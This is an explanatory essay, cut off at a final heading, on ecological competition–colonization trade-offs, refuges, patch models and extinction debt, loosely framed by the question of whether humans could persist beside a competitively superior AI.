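# Competition–colonization trade-offs and spatial refuges: how weaker competitors persist, and whether humans could persist beside a superior AI

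## Why a weaker competitor is expected to disappear

A species that loses to another wherever the two meet often survives in the same region for a very long time. Two explanations for this are competition–colonization trade-offs and spatial refuges. Under a competition–colonization trade-off, the weaker competitor reaches empty ground faster and lives in the gaps that the stronger one has not yet filled. A refuge is a place or condition in which the weaker competitor can maintain itself because the stronger one is absent or does badly there. Ecologists developed these ideas for plants, animals and microbes, but the ideas also bear on whether humans would have to vanish if AI systems came to outcompete them for land, energy and work, or could persist as some weaker competitors do.

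The usual starting point is the competitive exclusion principle. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1960) summarized it as "Complete competitors cannot coexist", and admitted that all four words are ambiguous. His longer version says that if two populations that do not interbreed live in exactly the same way and share the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually replace the other entirely. Hardin thought the condition about speed would almost always be met, since no two things in the real world are precisely equal.

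Hardin explained the arithmetic with an imaginary savings bank that pays one depositor 2 percent compound interest and another 2.01 percent. Whenever their joint holdings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each man in proportion to what he has. The confiscations don't change the ratio between the two fortunes, but the interest shifts it toward the same depositor every year, so he ends up with everything. The limit on joint wealth stands for the finite food and shelter of a habitat, and the interest stands for offspring. If the two men start with equal amounts, the richer one needs about 7,000 years to become twice as rich as the other, and the poorer one is down to his last penny only after about 190,000 years. This did not trouble Hardin, who had geological time in mind.

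### Two species in one tube

The classic laboratory demonstration comes from Georgy Gause's *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria. He put twenty cells each of *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* into a tube with 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution, and kept other tubes with one species alone. He fed them a bacterium that does not multiply in the solution, so he could fix the ration. Every day he removed a tenth of the contents, counted the cells in it and destroyed them. He then spun the tube in a centrifuge and replaced the liquid with fresh solution containing the same dose of bacteria. Every other day he also washed the cells to remove their waste. Because a *P. aurelia* cell has only about four tenths of the volume of a *P. caudatum* cell, he compared the species by total volume rather than by number of cells.

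When grown alone, each species increased until food ran short and then held roughly steady. When grown together, both increased for about eight days, until they were using all the available food. After that, neither could grow except at the other's expense, and *P. caudatum* declined. Gause reported that competition under these conditions always ended with one species entirely displaced. He also paired each *Paramecium* species with a third protozoan, *Stylonychia pustulata*, which lost every time.

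A second series, with less food and a solution that suited the cells better, shows how the displacement works. On the same ration, *P. aurelia* alone levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64, so a unit of *P. caudatum* eats about 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*. On the fifth day the mixed tube held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Together they ate as much as 65 + 25 × 1.64 = 106 units of *P. aurelia*, almost exactly the 105 that the food could support. From then on, the daily sampling acted like the confiscations in Hardin's bank. It removed a tenth of both populations each day, which freed some food, and both species grew to use it. But *P. aurelia* multiplies faster (about 1.12 a day against 0.79 when growth is unrestricted), so it regained more than it had lost, and *P. caudatum* regained less than it had lost.

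*P. aurelia* grew faster because the waste of the bacterium that Gause used as food held *P. caudatum* back. In later work without that bacterium, he and two colleagues found that *P. caudatum* had the higher rate of increase, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better. Which species should win then depends on whether fast feeding or tolerance matters more in the tube. The superior competitor is the species that wins when both try to hold the same site, as *P. aurelia* did in the earlier tubes, and the inferior competitor is the one that loses, as *P. caudatum* did. "Superior" means only this, and a change of conditions can reverse the ranking.

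The mathematics that Gause was testing came from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. For two species, the growth rate per head of species 1 is

r₁ + a₁₁N₁ + a₁₂N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the abundances, r₁ is the growth rate when both species are scarce, a₁₁ is the effect of species 1 on itself and a₁₂ is the effect of species 2 on species 1. Between competitors both effects are negative. When Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *gauseR*, fitted these equations to Gause's *Paramecium* counts with modern software, the curves lay close to the data. The same equations failed on a well-known record of a predatory mite and its prey living on a grid of oranges, where the animals had to move from one fruit to another.

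### What the principle takes for granted

Gause built his tubes to meet the theory's strict assumptions: one well-mixed place, a single shared limit on growth, constant conditions, and enough time for a small advantage to eliminate the weaker competitor.

Gause soon found two species that coexisted where conditions were not uniform. In *The Principles of Biocoenology*, he described growing *P. aurelia* with another relative, *P. bursaria*, on bacteria and yeast. The bacteria stayed in the upper layer of the liquid and the yeast sank to the bottom. *P. aurelia* made better use of the bacteria and *P. bursaria* of the yeast, and both species persisted, although either could live anywhere in the tube. If he added too much of one and too little of the other, the old proportions generally returned. Food may not fully explain the persistence of *P. bursaria*, which also coexisted with *P. caudatum*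 in Gause's cultures. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* points out that *P. bursaria* carries green algae inside its cells, and may benefit both from the sugars they make and from chemicals that harm its rivals.

The requirement of a single shared limit has a more general form. Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, trace it to a theorem by Simon Levin: in a large class of models, the number of species that can stably coexist at equilibrium is no greater than the number of limiting factors. Predators and differences between places can count as limiting factors, as food does, if they affect the species' growth independently. Even this version rests on further assumptions. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, showed that the earlier proofs all assumed that each species'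 growth rate was a linear function of the resources, and they built a model without that assumption in which any number of species can coexist on four resources.

The exclusion principle assumes constant conditions and unlimited time, and nature seems to violate these assumptions most openly. Many species of microscopic algae live together in the open water of lakes and seas, which is about as close to a well-stirred tube as nature comes, and in summer they compete for very scarce nutrients. By the exclusion principle, only one species should remain. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, observed that most objections to the principle rest on the belief that equilibrium is never reached. If conditions change before the slower species is gone, it may start to grow faster than its competitor.

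By Hardin's reasoning, the plankton do not refute the principle, because no observation could. If two similar species coexist, a believer in the principle will look for some overlooked difference between them, and will probably find one. Hardin compared the principle to Newton's first law, which nobody can test alone because no body is ever free of outside forces. Only the whole system of ideas around the law can be tested against evidence. He also did not think theory could predict which species would lose. Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle in closed containers for more than a decade, and one species always died out, but under certain fixed conditions it was not always the same one. The principle does imply that wherever a weaker competitor survives beside a stronger one, something must explain its survival.

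### A test for lasting coexistence

Two species found together today may not both be there in a century, so ecologists want more than a joint sighting before saying that they coexist. Clark and colleagues find several definitions of coexistence in use, some of which conflict. The most useful one here is stable coexistence, in which each species increases when it is rare and the other is common, so neither is lost. *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria*, which feed in separate layers, come close to this.

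The corresponding test, called increase when rare, checks whether a few individuals of one species multiply when added to the other at its normal abundance, and then repeats this with the roles swapped. In the equation above, with N₁ near zero and N₂ at its normal level K₂, species 1 increases if r₁ + a₁₂K₂ is above zero. Gause's figures allow a rough version of the test, assuming that the daily sampling is a steady loss and that the two species compete only for food. A full tube of *P. aurelia* loses a tenth of its cells a day. Its maximum growth rate is 1.12 a day, so to replace them it must leave about 9 percent of the opportunity for growth unused. A few cells of *P. caudatum* could grow on that remainder at about 0.79 × 0.09 = 0.07 a day, but they also lose 0.10, so they decline by about 3 percent a day. With the roles swapped, *P. aurelia* gains about 4 percent a day. Only *P. aurelia*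 increases when rare, so it is expected to exclude *P. caudatum*. This calculation gives only the direction of displacement; Gause said that its speed needed more work.

According to *The Invasion Criterion*, passing the test in both directions generally requires each species to limit itself more than it limits the other. The two layers of food create this condition. A few *P. aurelia* among many *P. bursaria* find suspended bacteria that few other cells are eating.

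The test has known limits. Schreiber (2022), in *Does deterministic coexistence theory matter in a finite world*, notes that for two species it is sound in the standard models only if neither suffers from scarcity itself, as an animal does when it can no longer find mates. Those models also treat populations as continuous quantities. Real populations have a limited number of individuals, which can all die by chance, and it is largely unknown how well the test predicts how long such populations coexist. Clark and colleagues add that with many species, positive growth from rarity does not guarantee that all of them persist. Even the culture of *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria* did not always return to its usual mixture. From some starting proportions, where the cells' waste products hindered *P. aurelia*, it settled at a different one.

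### Three ways to persist

All of this concerns a single site, but most species live across many. A patch is a site that can be empty or occupied by one local population or one individual. For example, a single mesquite bush is a patch for the scale insects that feed on it. When there are many patches, an inferior competitor can survive in three main ways.

A weaker competitor can persist by reaching empty patches first and sending out offspring before the superior competitor arrives. It can also persist in a refuge, a place or condition that the superior competitor cannot use or does badly in. Or it can live among the superior competitor and still do relatively well in some of the places they share, provided that it faces less crowding there when it becomes rare. Ecologists call this the spatial storage effect.

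A weaker competitor that reaches a patch first holds it only until the stronger one arrives, so it survives across the region only because new patches keep opening up. The scale insects just mentioned live in a similar way, though predators and parasites are what remove them. Gause cites observations from New Mexico, where the shrubs cover thousands of square miles and the insects occur only in scattered colonies. Their enemies find and destroy each colony, but by then the wind or the feet of birds have carried young insects to other shrubs.

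A refuge and a relative advantage depend instead on differences between places, and they last as long as those differences do. Gause also tested a refuge in the laboratory, again with a predator in place of a competitor. In a clear broth, the predator *Didinium* ate every *Paramecium* and then starved. When he left a layer of oat sediment where *Paramecium* could hide, the outcome varied from tube to tube. In one batch of 30 tubes, the prey were gone from four after two days. In another batch of 25, the predators had died out in eight after six days, leaving only *Paramecium*. Some prey strayed out of the sediment or hid badly, so the refuge improved their odds of survival but did not guarantee it.

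### How far each kind of evidence reaches

The evidence for these routes is of very different kinds. A mathematical model shows with certainty what follows from its assumptions, but Armstrong and McGehee's result shows that changing one assumption can turn coexistence from impossible to possible for any number of species. A laboratory experiment shows that living organisms behave as the model describes, at least under the chosen conditions. Those conditions matter a great deal, as Gause found in a stage of his work that he called "alchemical". In his first trials, in a thin oat broth, each *Stylonychia mytilus* took up the room of about 5.5 *Paramecium*, but in a richer broth with wild bacteria, *Paramecium* suppressed *Stylonychia*.

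Field studies lack such controls. Ecologists can often show that two species divide up their surroundings, for example with one on wet soil and the other on dry, but this does not prove that the division keeps them both there. Peter Chesson argued in *What should we measure for strong tests of coexistence hypotheses?* (2016) that a credible test has to demonstrate a stabilizing effect, which helps a species recover when it becomes rare. Such demonstrations are scarce, and because several mechanisms probably act at once in most natural systems, it is hard to attribute the effect to any one of them. A field pattern that fits a model is therefore weaker evidence for it than it appears.

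A historical case, such as a small people that outlasted an expanding empire, is an even weaker test. It happened once, and nobody can rerun it without, for example, the mountains where the people took refuge. Groups that vanished have also left fewer records than groups that survived, so a collection of survivors makes survival look more likely than it was. Such a case can show that persistence was possible, and sometimes what the people involved believed had made it possible.

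No one has yet observed humans competing with a superior AI, so arguments about the outcome rely on the structure of the ecological models. Their strength depends on how well the two cases match on what counts as a patch, what limits each side's growth, and whether the stronger side leaves anything unused. Hardin himself applied exclusion to trade. He noted that merchants who expect to lose a price war form cartels or lobby for protective laws, and that societies pass antimonopoly statutes to stop one competitor from eliminating the rest. *Paramecium* can do nothing comparable, so an argument that applies the test-tube results directly to people leaves out the means they have most often used to try to escape exclusion.

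## Patch models: how a faster colonizer outlasts a stronger competitor

In Gause's tubes the weaker species had nowhere else to go, but in patch models it can colonize other places. These models treat a region as many similar patches linked by colonists, and they track only the share of patches each species holds, not the number of individuals in each patch. The ecologist Richard Levins published the basic version, for a single species, in 1969.

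Write p for the species' occupancy, the fraction of all patches that it holds. Local populations die out at a rate m, so the species loses mp patches per unit of time. Each occupied patch would seed c others per unit of time if all of them were open. Only the fraction 1 − p is open, so the species gains cp(1 − p). Together,

dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − mp

Occupancy settles where gains equal losses, at c(1 − p) = m, which gives p = 1 − m/c. If m = 0.1 and c = 0.2 per year, a local population lasts ten years on average, and the species settles at 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, or half of all patches. A species whose c is below m dies out even without competitors.

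The remaining share, m/c, is always empty, though which patches are empty changes over time. Even the strongest competitor leaves these gaps, because its populations keep dying and its colonists take time to find empty patches. A weaker species can live in those gaps. The equation also assumes that colonists reach every patch equally easily and that there are too many patches for chance to matter.

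### Adding a weaker species

Now put a second species in the region and let the first one always evict it. When a colonist of species 1 lands on a patch that species 2 holds, species 1 takes the patch at once. Ecologists call this displacement. A colonist of species 2 that lands on a patch of species 1 simply dies. The equations become

dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − m₁p₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − m₂p₂ − c₁p₁p₂

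The last term is the rate at which species 1 evicts species 2. Species 1 sends out c₁p₁ colonists, and a fraction p₂ of them land on patches occupied by species 2. Species 2 does not appear in the upper equation, so species 1, the stronger competitor, increases from rarity whenever c₁ exceeds m₁. For stable coexistence, a few patches of species 2 must also be able to multiply once species 1 has reached its normal level.

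Suppose both species have the same m. The empty share is m/c₁, so each patch of species 2 seeds c₂m/c₁ new ones per unit of time. It dies out by itself at rate m and suffers eviction at rate c₁p₁, which equals c₁ − m. The two losses add up to exactly c₁. Species 2 increases when rare if its gains exceed that, or

c₂ > c₁²/m

With m = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.2, the weaker species needs a colonization rate above 0.4 to persist. At c₂ = 0.3, it colonizes faster than the stronger species and would hold two thirds of the patches if it lived alone, compared with the stronger one's half. Beside the stronger one, each of its patches seeds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 new ones a year and is lost at a rate of 0.2, so the species dies out. At c₂ = 0.6, each patch seeds 0.30 new ones a year against the same loss of 0.20, so the species spreads until it holds m/c₁ − c₁/c₂ = 0.5 − 0.33, or one sixth of the patches, and a third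 of the region stays empty.

The colonization rate the weaker species needs grows with the square of c₁ because a stronger species that spreads faster harms it in two ways. Doubling c₁ to 0.4 raises the stronger species' share of patches from 0.5 to 0.75. This halves the empty share, so each colonist of the weaker species is half as likely to find an opening. The weaker species also loses its patches twice as fast, at 0.4 a year. To break even, it needs four times the colonization rate, 1.6 instead of 0.4. A strong competitor that also spreads quickly, as an AI system might, is the hardest kind to outlast by colonizing faster.

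Dividing the condition by c₁ gives c₂/c₁ > c₁/m, where c₁/m is one divided by the share of space that the stronger species leaves empty. If it leaves half, the weaker species must colonize more than twice as fast, and if it leaves a twentieth, more than twenty times as fast. *Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage*, a textbook chapter, applies the model to abandoned farm fields, where annual plants arrive early and perennials end up with about 95 percent of the space. It uses a guessed colonization rate of 0.9 a year for the perennials and assumes that 1 percent of the ground stays free, which puts the annuals' rate at about 90 a year, a hundred times higher. The chapter presents this as a rough calculation and describes its assumption of equal death rates as ridiculous, because annuals die every year by definition.

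With unequal death rates the condition is

c₂ > c₁(c₁ + m₂ − m₁)/m₁

In the example, doubling the weaker species' death rate to 0.2 raises the colonization rate it needs from 0.4 to 0.6. Halving the stronger species' death rate to 0.05 raises it from 0.4 to 1.0. The weaker species thus depends more on how often its rival's populations die than on how often its own do. Disturbance that hits both species equally helps the weaker one, up to a point. If m rises from 0.1 to 0.15 for both, the stronger species drops from 50 to 25 percent of the patches, and the weaker one, still at c₂ = 0.6, climbs from 17 to 42 percent.

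### Where the idea came from

The argument is older than Levins's equation. Skellam (1951), in *Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations*, considered two annual plants whose seeds fall at random over spots of ground, each large enough for one plant. Wherever seeds of both land together, the stronger species wins, perhaps because it germinates earlier. The weaker one grows only on spots that no seed of the stronger one has reached. Skellam worked out how many more seeds it must make to survive there. If X is the fraction of usable spots that the stronger species fills, the ratio of seed outputs must exceed

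−X / ((1 − X) ln(1 − X))

When the stronger plant fills 20 percent of the spots, the weaker plant can persist with 12 percent more seeds than its competitor. It needs about 1.4 times as many at 50 percent, 3.9 times at 90 percent and 21.5 times at 99 percent. The eviction equations require a larger advantage, twofold at 50 percent and tenfold at 90 percent. Skellam's requirement is lower because his plants compete as seedlings and every spot reopens the next year, so newcomers never displace established plants.

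Skellam also gave his two species a second, poorer habitat. The stronger plant made 400 seeds and the weaker one 2,000. In the rich habitat, the stronger plant filled 98 percent of the spots. The weaker one made five times as many seeds as its rival but would have needed 12.7 times as many to survive there. In the poor habitat, the stronger plant could not replace itself, and the weaker one filled 80 percent of the spots. Skellam thought this might explain why some species thrive only in unpromising places. The weaker plant in this example survives because it has a refuge, but it can use the refuge because it makes so many seeds.

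del Faro Odi and Torres (2005), in *An extension of some classic results on species competition in structured habitats*, showed that Skellam's scheme also holds three species in one uniform habitat, if seed output rises from 140 to 400 to 1,140 as competitive strength falls. The species then fill 51, 38 and 3.5 percent of the spots. They also let the weaker of two species win a tenth of the direct contests, and found that it then needs less of an advantage in seeds.

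Twenty years after Skellam, Levins and Culver (1971), in *Regional Coexistence of Species and Competition between Rare Species*, considered a group of predatory ants in Colorado that were all rare, yet shared fewer microhabitats than expected, as if they had been competing. Species that hold few patches should seldom meet, so it was hard to see how competition between them could matter. Levins and Culver first noted that a species can be rare even when its habitat is not scarce. In the one-species equation, lowering m/c from 0.99 to 0.90 raises occupancy from 1 to 10 percent, so small differences between similar species can make one common and the other rare.

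They then let two species share patches. In one version, a competitor's presence raises a species' local extinction rate, and in the other it lowers the rate of successful migration. If each species would hold 1 percent of the patches when alone, an established species can keep a newcomer out by roughly doubling the newcomer's extinction rate wherever the two meet. Competition through migration keeps the newcomer out only if it completely stops successful migration into occupied patches.

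Neither version includes eviction, the removal of one species when a colonist of the other arrives, and neither requires the better competitor to be the worse traveler. Making the extra extinction extremely severe does not turn the model into the eviction model. Under Levins and Culver's equation, a competitor that holds even a tiny share of the patches would then exclude the other species everywhere, whereas in the eviction model a fast colonizer survives beside a stronger species that holds half the region.

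Later authors nevertheless often credit the 1971 paper with the eviction hierarchy. Aguirre, Capitán and Alonso (2026), for example, describe it in *Coexistence Coalitions in Propagule Disperser Quasi-Communities* as a model in which colonists of one species replace established residents of the other. Henry Horn and Robert MacArthur's 1972 paper on competition among fugitive species is also regularly listed among the theory's precursors. Most accounts trace the two eviction equations to Alan Hastings's *Disturbance, coexistence, history, and competition for space* (1980). Connolly and Muko (2003), writing about animals that compete for space on the sea floor, cite Hastings for the rule that a dominant species always displaces a subordinate one. They contrast this rule with pre-emption, under which an established adult keeps its place and larvae can settle only on vacant ground. The difference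 matters because, as Aguirre and colleagues note, patch models of this kind generally leave only one species under strict pre-emption.

### Many species in one hierarchy

In 1994, David Tilman extended Hastings's model to any number of species, prompted by the prairie at Cedar Creek in Minnesota. The dominant plants there competed strongly only for soil nitrogen, and two bluestem grasses were the best competitors for it, so they should have crowded out everything else. Yet the plots they dominated were the most diverse. In abandoned fields, Tilman had also seen weaker competitors become abundant before stronger ones.

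He ranked the species from the strongest competitor, 1, to the weakest, and gave each the power to evict all those below it:

dpᵢ/dt = cᵢpᵢ(1 − p₁ − … − pᵢ) − mpᵢ − (c₁p₁ + … + cᵢ₋₁pᵢ₋₁)pᵢ

Each species gains patches that neither it nor a stronger species holds, and loses patches to death and to stronger species. Because weaker species don't affect stronger ones, the equations can be solved one at a time, starting with the strongest species. Any number of species can coexist if each colonizes fast enough to persist in the patches that stronger species leave.

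How fast that is depends on the "niche shadow" of each species, the range of colonization rates that it closes to weaker competitors. The shadow of species i runs from its own rate cᵢ up to a threshold ℓᵢ, and any weaker competitor whose rate falls in that range dies out. The thresholds follow a simple rule:

ℓᵢ = cᵢ²/ℓᵢ₋₁, with ℓ₀ = m

In the running example, the strongest species has a colonization rate of 0.2 and excludes weaker species with rates up to 0.04/0.1 = 0.4, which is the condition derived above. The second species, with a rate of 0.6, raises that threshold to 0.36/0.4 = 0.9. A third species with a rate of 1.2 exceeds the new threshold and occupies one twelfth of the patches at equilibrium.

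A species that colonizes barely fast enough to persist beside stronger competitors shuts out only those weaker competitors whose colonization rates are not much higher than its own. If the second species had a rate of 0.45, it would hold only about 6 percent of the patches and shut out no weaker competitor with a rate above 0.51. Living alone at that rate, it would hold 78 percent and shut out every weaker competitor with a rate below 2.0. The strongest species thus helps the third persist by keeping the second scarce.

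Tilman also found the colonization rates that would produce a pattern of abundance common among prairie grasses, in which each species takes a fixed fraction d of the ground that the stronger ones leave. The rates are cᵢ = m/(1 − d)²ⁱ⁻¹. If each species takes 20 percent of what is left, each must colonize about 1.56 times as fast as the one ranked just above it.

Real species' colonization rates are not spaced to allow coexistence, and small deviations from the required spacing eliminate many species in a tightly packed sequence. In *Coexistence of many species under a random competition–colonization trade-off*, Miller, Clenet and colleagues (2024) therefore drew the rates at random, ranked slower colonizers as better competitors, and calculated which species would persist. About half did, whether the pool held a handful of species or more than a thousand, and for several very different distributions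 of the rates.

The niche shadow explains why half the species survive. The first species above a threshold sits some distance X above it, and for small X its shadow extends roughly the same distance further up the scale. A stretch of that length contains one species on average, so each survivor excludes about one other. A larger pool has more shadows, but they are proportionally shorter, so about half the species still survive.

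The number of survivors varies little around its average. For a pool of 1,000 species, Miller and colleagues' formula gives between about 470 and 530 survivors in most cases. Even in a pool of ten, the chance that all the species coexist is only about 1 in 500. The strongest competitor always persists, but apart from small effects at the two ends of the ranking, a species' rank does not affect its chance of surviving. The survivors are more evenly spaced than a random selection would be. Introducing species one at a time from a fixed pool leads to the same final community, as long as species that fail at first can try again. If every newcomer is a new species with one chance to enter, diversity still grows without limit, but only with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

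This is better news for a weaker competitor than the two-species condition suggests, because survival requires the trade-off but not a carefully chosen colonization rate. Miller and colleagues built the trade-off into their model by making faster colonizers weaker competitors, and they say only fieldwork can show how often this holds in nature. They also gave all species the same death rate and assumed that stronger competitors evict weaker ones instantly. Vincent Calcagno and colleagues, whom they cite, relaxed the strict competitive ranking and the eviction rule, and found that the details changed but species could still coexist.

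The equations also assume an unlimited number of patches, so a species can persist at any occupancy above zero. Buttel, Durrett and Levin (2002), in *Competition and Species Packing in Patchy Environments*, call infinite coexistence an artifact, partly of this kind of assumption and partly of the strict ranking and instant takeover. They studied a version in which all species colonize equally fast and the better competitors die sooner. Because each species must hold at least one site, N sites can support at most about 20 log₁₀ N species in this version. Dividing a hectare at Cedar Creek into 100 million sites, each one centimetre square, gives a limit of 160 species, close to the 200 or so that live there.

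They did not take the match as support, because they had chosen the size of a site themselves. A fairer test compares two areas. North America is about a billion times larger than the plot, and the formula gives it only about twice as many species, while the real number is about a hundred times higher. They got a more realistic relation between area and diversity by simulating individual organisms that die and reproduce by chance. On 160,000 sites, with new species added at a low rate, about 45 species persisted when offspring could land anywhere. About 120 persisted when offspring could reach only the four neighboring sites, since species that spread locally meet fewer of their rivals. Limited space thus keeps diversity well below what the equations allow, but slow mixing lets more species persist.

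### Destroying some of the patches

Disturbance kills a local population and leaves an empty patch that anyone can recolonize. Habitat destruction removes the patch itself, as when a parking lot replaces a meadow. Sean Nee and Robert May asked in 1992 what this does to two species that coexist by competition and colonization. If a fraction D of the patches is gone for good, colonists that land there die, and the equations change only in the space available:

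dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − D − p₁) − mp₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − D − p₁ − p₂) − mp₂ − c₁p₁p₂

The stronger species settles at 1 − D − m/c₁, so it loses one occupied patch for every patch destroyed. The weaker one settles at m/c₁ − (c₁/c₂)(1 − D), which rises with D. This is because the intact habitat that the stronger species leaves unoccupied stays at m/c₁ of the region, while evictions become rarer. The table uses the running example, with m = 0.1, and includes the third species from above. All figures are fractions of the original number of patches, after occupancy has settled.

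| Patches destroyed | Strongest species (c = 0.2) | Second species (c = 0.6) | Third species (c = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

Destroying 30 percent of the patches cuts the share of patches occupied by the strongest species from 0.50 to 0.20 and raises the second species' share from 0.17 to 0.27. At 50 percent the strongest species disappears, and the second is twice as common as in the intact region. Further destruction only reduces the second species, because its stronger competitor is already gone. It disappears once 83 percent of the patches are destroyed.

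The third species cannot persist when the second is common, so it vanishes when 25 percent of the patches are destroyed, long before the strongest competitor does. If colonists can arrive from elsewhere, it returns once two thirds of the patches are gone and the second species is in decline.

Zhang, Bearup and colleagues (2023), in *Complex nonmonotonic responses of biodiversity to habitat destruction*, found the same alternation in larger communities. A decline in species 1 helps species 2, which harms species 3, which helps species 4, and all these trends reverse when species 1 dies out. They modeled fragmentation, the breaking up of the remaining habitat, separately from habitat loss by reducing every species' colonization rate as the remaining habitat became less connected. In communities of three to 25 species, diversity rose and fell several times as either loss or fragmentation increased,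 but it always declined in the end. The swings weakened but did not disappear when they relaxed the strict ranking of competitors.

Zhang and colleagues' model may help to explain why field studies disagree about whether fragmentation, apart from habitat loss, harms diversity. They also warn that a burst of diversity in a damaged landscape does not mean the landscape could withstand more damage, and that reconnecting fragments with corridors could reduce the number of species. However, these warnings rest on a model in which nothing moves between fragments, and existing surveys sample too few levels of habitat destruction to confirm the swings in diversity that the model predicts.

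### The extinction debt

The species approach the figures in the table slowly. Suppose someone destroys 60 percent of the patches at random. The strongest species immediately loses 60 percent of its populations, but it still holds half of the surviving patches, the same share as before, so it would look safe to a visitor. Yet each of its patches now seeds at most 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 new ones a year and dies out at a rate of 0.1, so the species will disappear unless habitat is restored or these rates change. It falls from 20 percent of the original patches to 12 percent after ten years, 3 percent after fifty and 1 percent after a hundred. The second species also declines at first, from 7 to about 5 percent, and then climbs to 23 percent as the stronger species evicts it less often.

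The decline is slowest when destruction has only just passed the fatal level. At exactly 50 percent destruction, the strongest species takes 480 years to fall to 1 percent of the original patches, or 48 times the average life of a local population. *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (Tilman, May and colleagues, 1994) introduced the term "extinction debt" for this delay, in which extinctions come generations after the destruction that causes them. Ecologists now often use the term for any delayed extinction after habitat loss, whichever species dies out first.

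In the 1994 model, further destruction removes species in order, from the best competitor to the poorest, and the same amount of added damage causes more extinctions where much of the habitat is already gone. A species without stronger rivals survives until destruction reaches 1 − m/c. In Tilman's evenly graded community, if each species takes 20 percent of what the stronger ones leave, the first five are lost for good at 20, 49, 67, 79 and 87 percent destruction. Raising destruction from 20 to 40 percent therefore removes no further species, while raising it from 65 to 85 percent removes two.

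*Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage* simulates this community with 25 percent of the habitat destroyed. The dominant species declines over hundreds of time units, and the next-best competitor replaces it as the most abundant. The prediction alarmed conservationists because the dominant species seems least in need of protection.

Craig Loehle and Bai-Lian Li disputed the prediction in 1996, but the order of extinction follows from the condition for coexistence. If the weaker species satisfies c₂ > c₁(c₁ + m₂ − m₁)/m₁, then c₂/m₂ must be larger than c₁/m₁, because c₁ is larger than m₁. A species living alone survives until the fraction of habitat destroyed reaches 1 − m/c, so the stronger species always goes extinct first. This order holds for any two species that coexist purely by eviction and colonization, and experimenters have looked for it in bacteria.

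The prediction that habitat destruction eliminates the stronger competitor first is weaker where it is doubtful that a competition–colonization trade-off keeps both species alive. A dominant species that is abundant because it also colonizes well would not be the first to go, but it would also exclude a weaker species that depended on speed alone, so something else would have to be keeping the weaker one alive. In the equations, colonists also land on destroyed ground as readily as on good habitat, which fits wind-blown seeds better than animals that can choose where to settle. And if the weaker species survives only because of a kind of place its rival cannot use, destroying that place removes the weaker species and leaves the stronger one unharmed.

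## Conditions under which the colonization advantage stops working

In the patch model, a colonist of the stronger species that lands on an occupied patch always takes it immediately. Few real organisms behave this way, and relaxing these assumptions changes the model's conclusions considerably.

### When occupants keep their patches

A mature tree does not die because a seed lands beneath it. Under pre-emption, colonists of both species can use only empty patches, and the equations become

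dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁ − p₂) − m₁p₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − m₂p₂

Under pre-emption, neither species can take over an occupied patch, so both depend on the empty share, E = 1 − p₁ − p₂. Species 1 grows while E is above m₁/c₁, and species 2 grows while E is above m₂/c₂. The species with the higher c/m can therefore keep growing after E has become too small for the other, and eventually excludes it. In the earlier example, m = 0.1 for both species, c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.6, so species 2 fills patches until only a sixth are empty. Each patch of species 1 then seeds 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.033 new ones a year and dies at a rate of 0.1, so species 1 disappears even though it is the better competitor.

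This happens from any starting mixture. Dividing each species' growth rate per patch by its own c and subtracting one from the other makes E cancel:

(1/c₁) d ln p₁/dt − (1/c₂) d ln p₂/dt = m₂/c₂ − m₁/c₁

The right-hand side is constant, so the balance shifts toward the same species every year, as it did in Hardin's bank. Both species persist only if their c/m ratios are exactly equal. Otherwise, only the species with the higher c/m survives under pre-emption in this model, even if it is the weaker competitor.

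Sarkar, Bringhurst and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent coexistence of social parasites*, found the same rule in a model of two ant species that exploit the colonies of a third, fungus-growing species in Panama. One parasite, the guest, lives in a host colony for years. The other, the raider, takes over the nest and soon destroys the colony. The guests' chemical defenses keep raiders out, so each host colony is a patch that only one parasite can hold. If both depended on this host alone, the one with the lower ratio of death to colonization would exclude the other. But the raider also attacks other host species, and in the model a steady supply of raiders from those nests lets both parasites persist.

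Aguirre and colleagues think displacement occurs among sea squirts and in Tilman's grasslands but is negligible in tropical forests. Grasslands and forests may differ because of what their plants compete for. A seedling that can grow on less nitrogen than an established neighbor leaves in the soil can gradually starve that neighbor, but a seedling in the shade of a tall adult has little chance. Pre-emption also occurs in animals. According to *Weak dispersal and landscape size inevitably promote local biodiversity in heterogeneous metacommunities*, the first species of *Daphnia* (water fleas) to reach a pool often monopolizes it.

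In *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead; long live the competition-colonization trade-off*, Yu and Wilson (2001) argued that trees compete by pre-emption, with each tree holding its site until it dies, so a competition–colonization trade-off alone cannot explain how tree species coexist. They proposed that species can still coexist if the density of patches varies from place to place and some species produce more offspring while others produce offspring that travel farther.

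Suppose species A produces ten offspring a year, and 60 percent of them reach a patch in areas where patches are dense, but only 5 percent do where patches are sparse. Species B produces four, of which 75 percent reach a patch in dense areas and 25 percent in sparse ones. A's colonization rate is then 6 in dense areas and 0.5 in sparse ones, while B's is 3 and 1. With equal death rates, A takes the dense areas and B the sparse ones. The location of habitat destruction then matters as much as the amount, because clearing the sparse areas removes B and leaves A unharmed. In the eviction model, the pattern of loss matters little or not at all.

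Yu and Wilson suspected that trade-offs between different stages of colonization are far more common in nature than trade-offs between colonization and competition.

### Competition among seedlings

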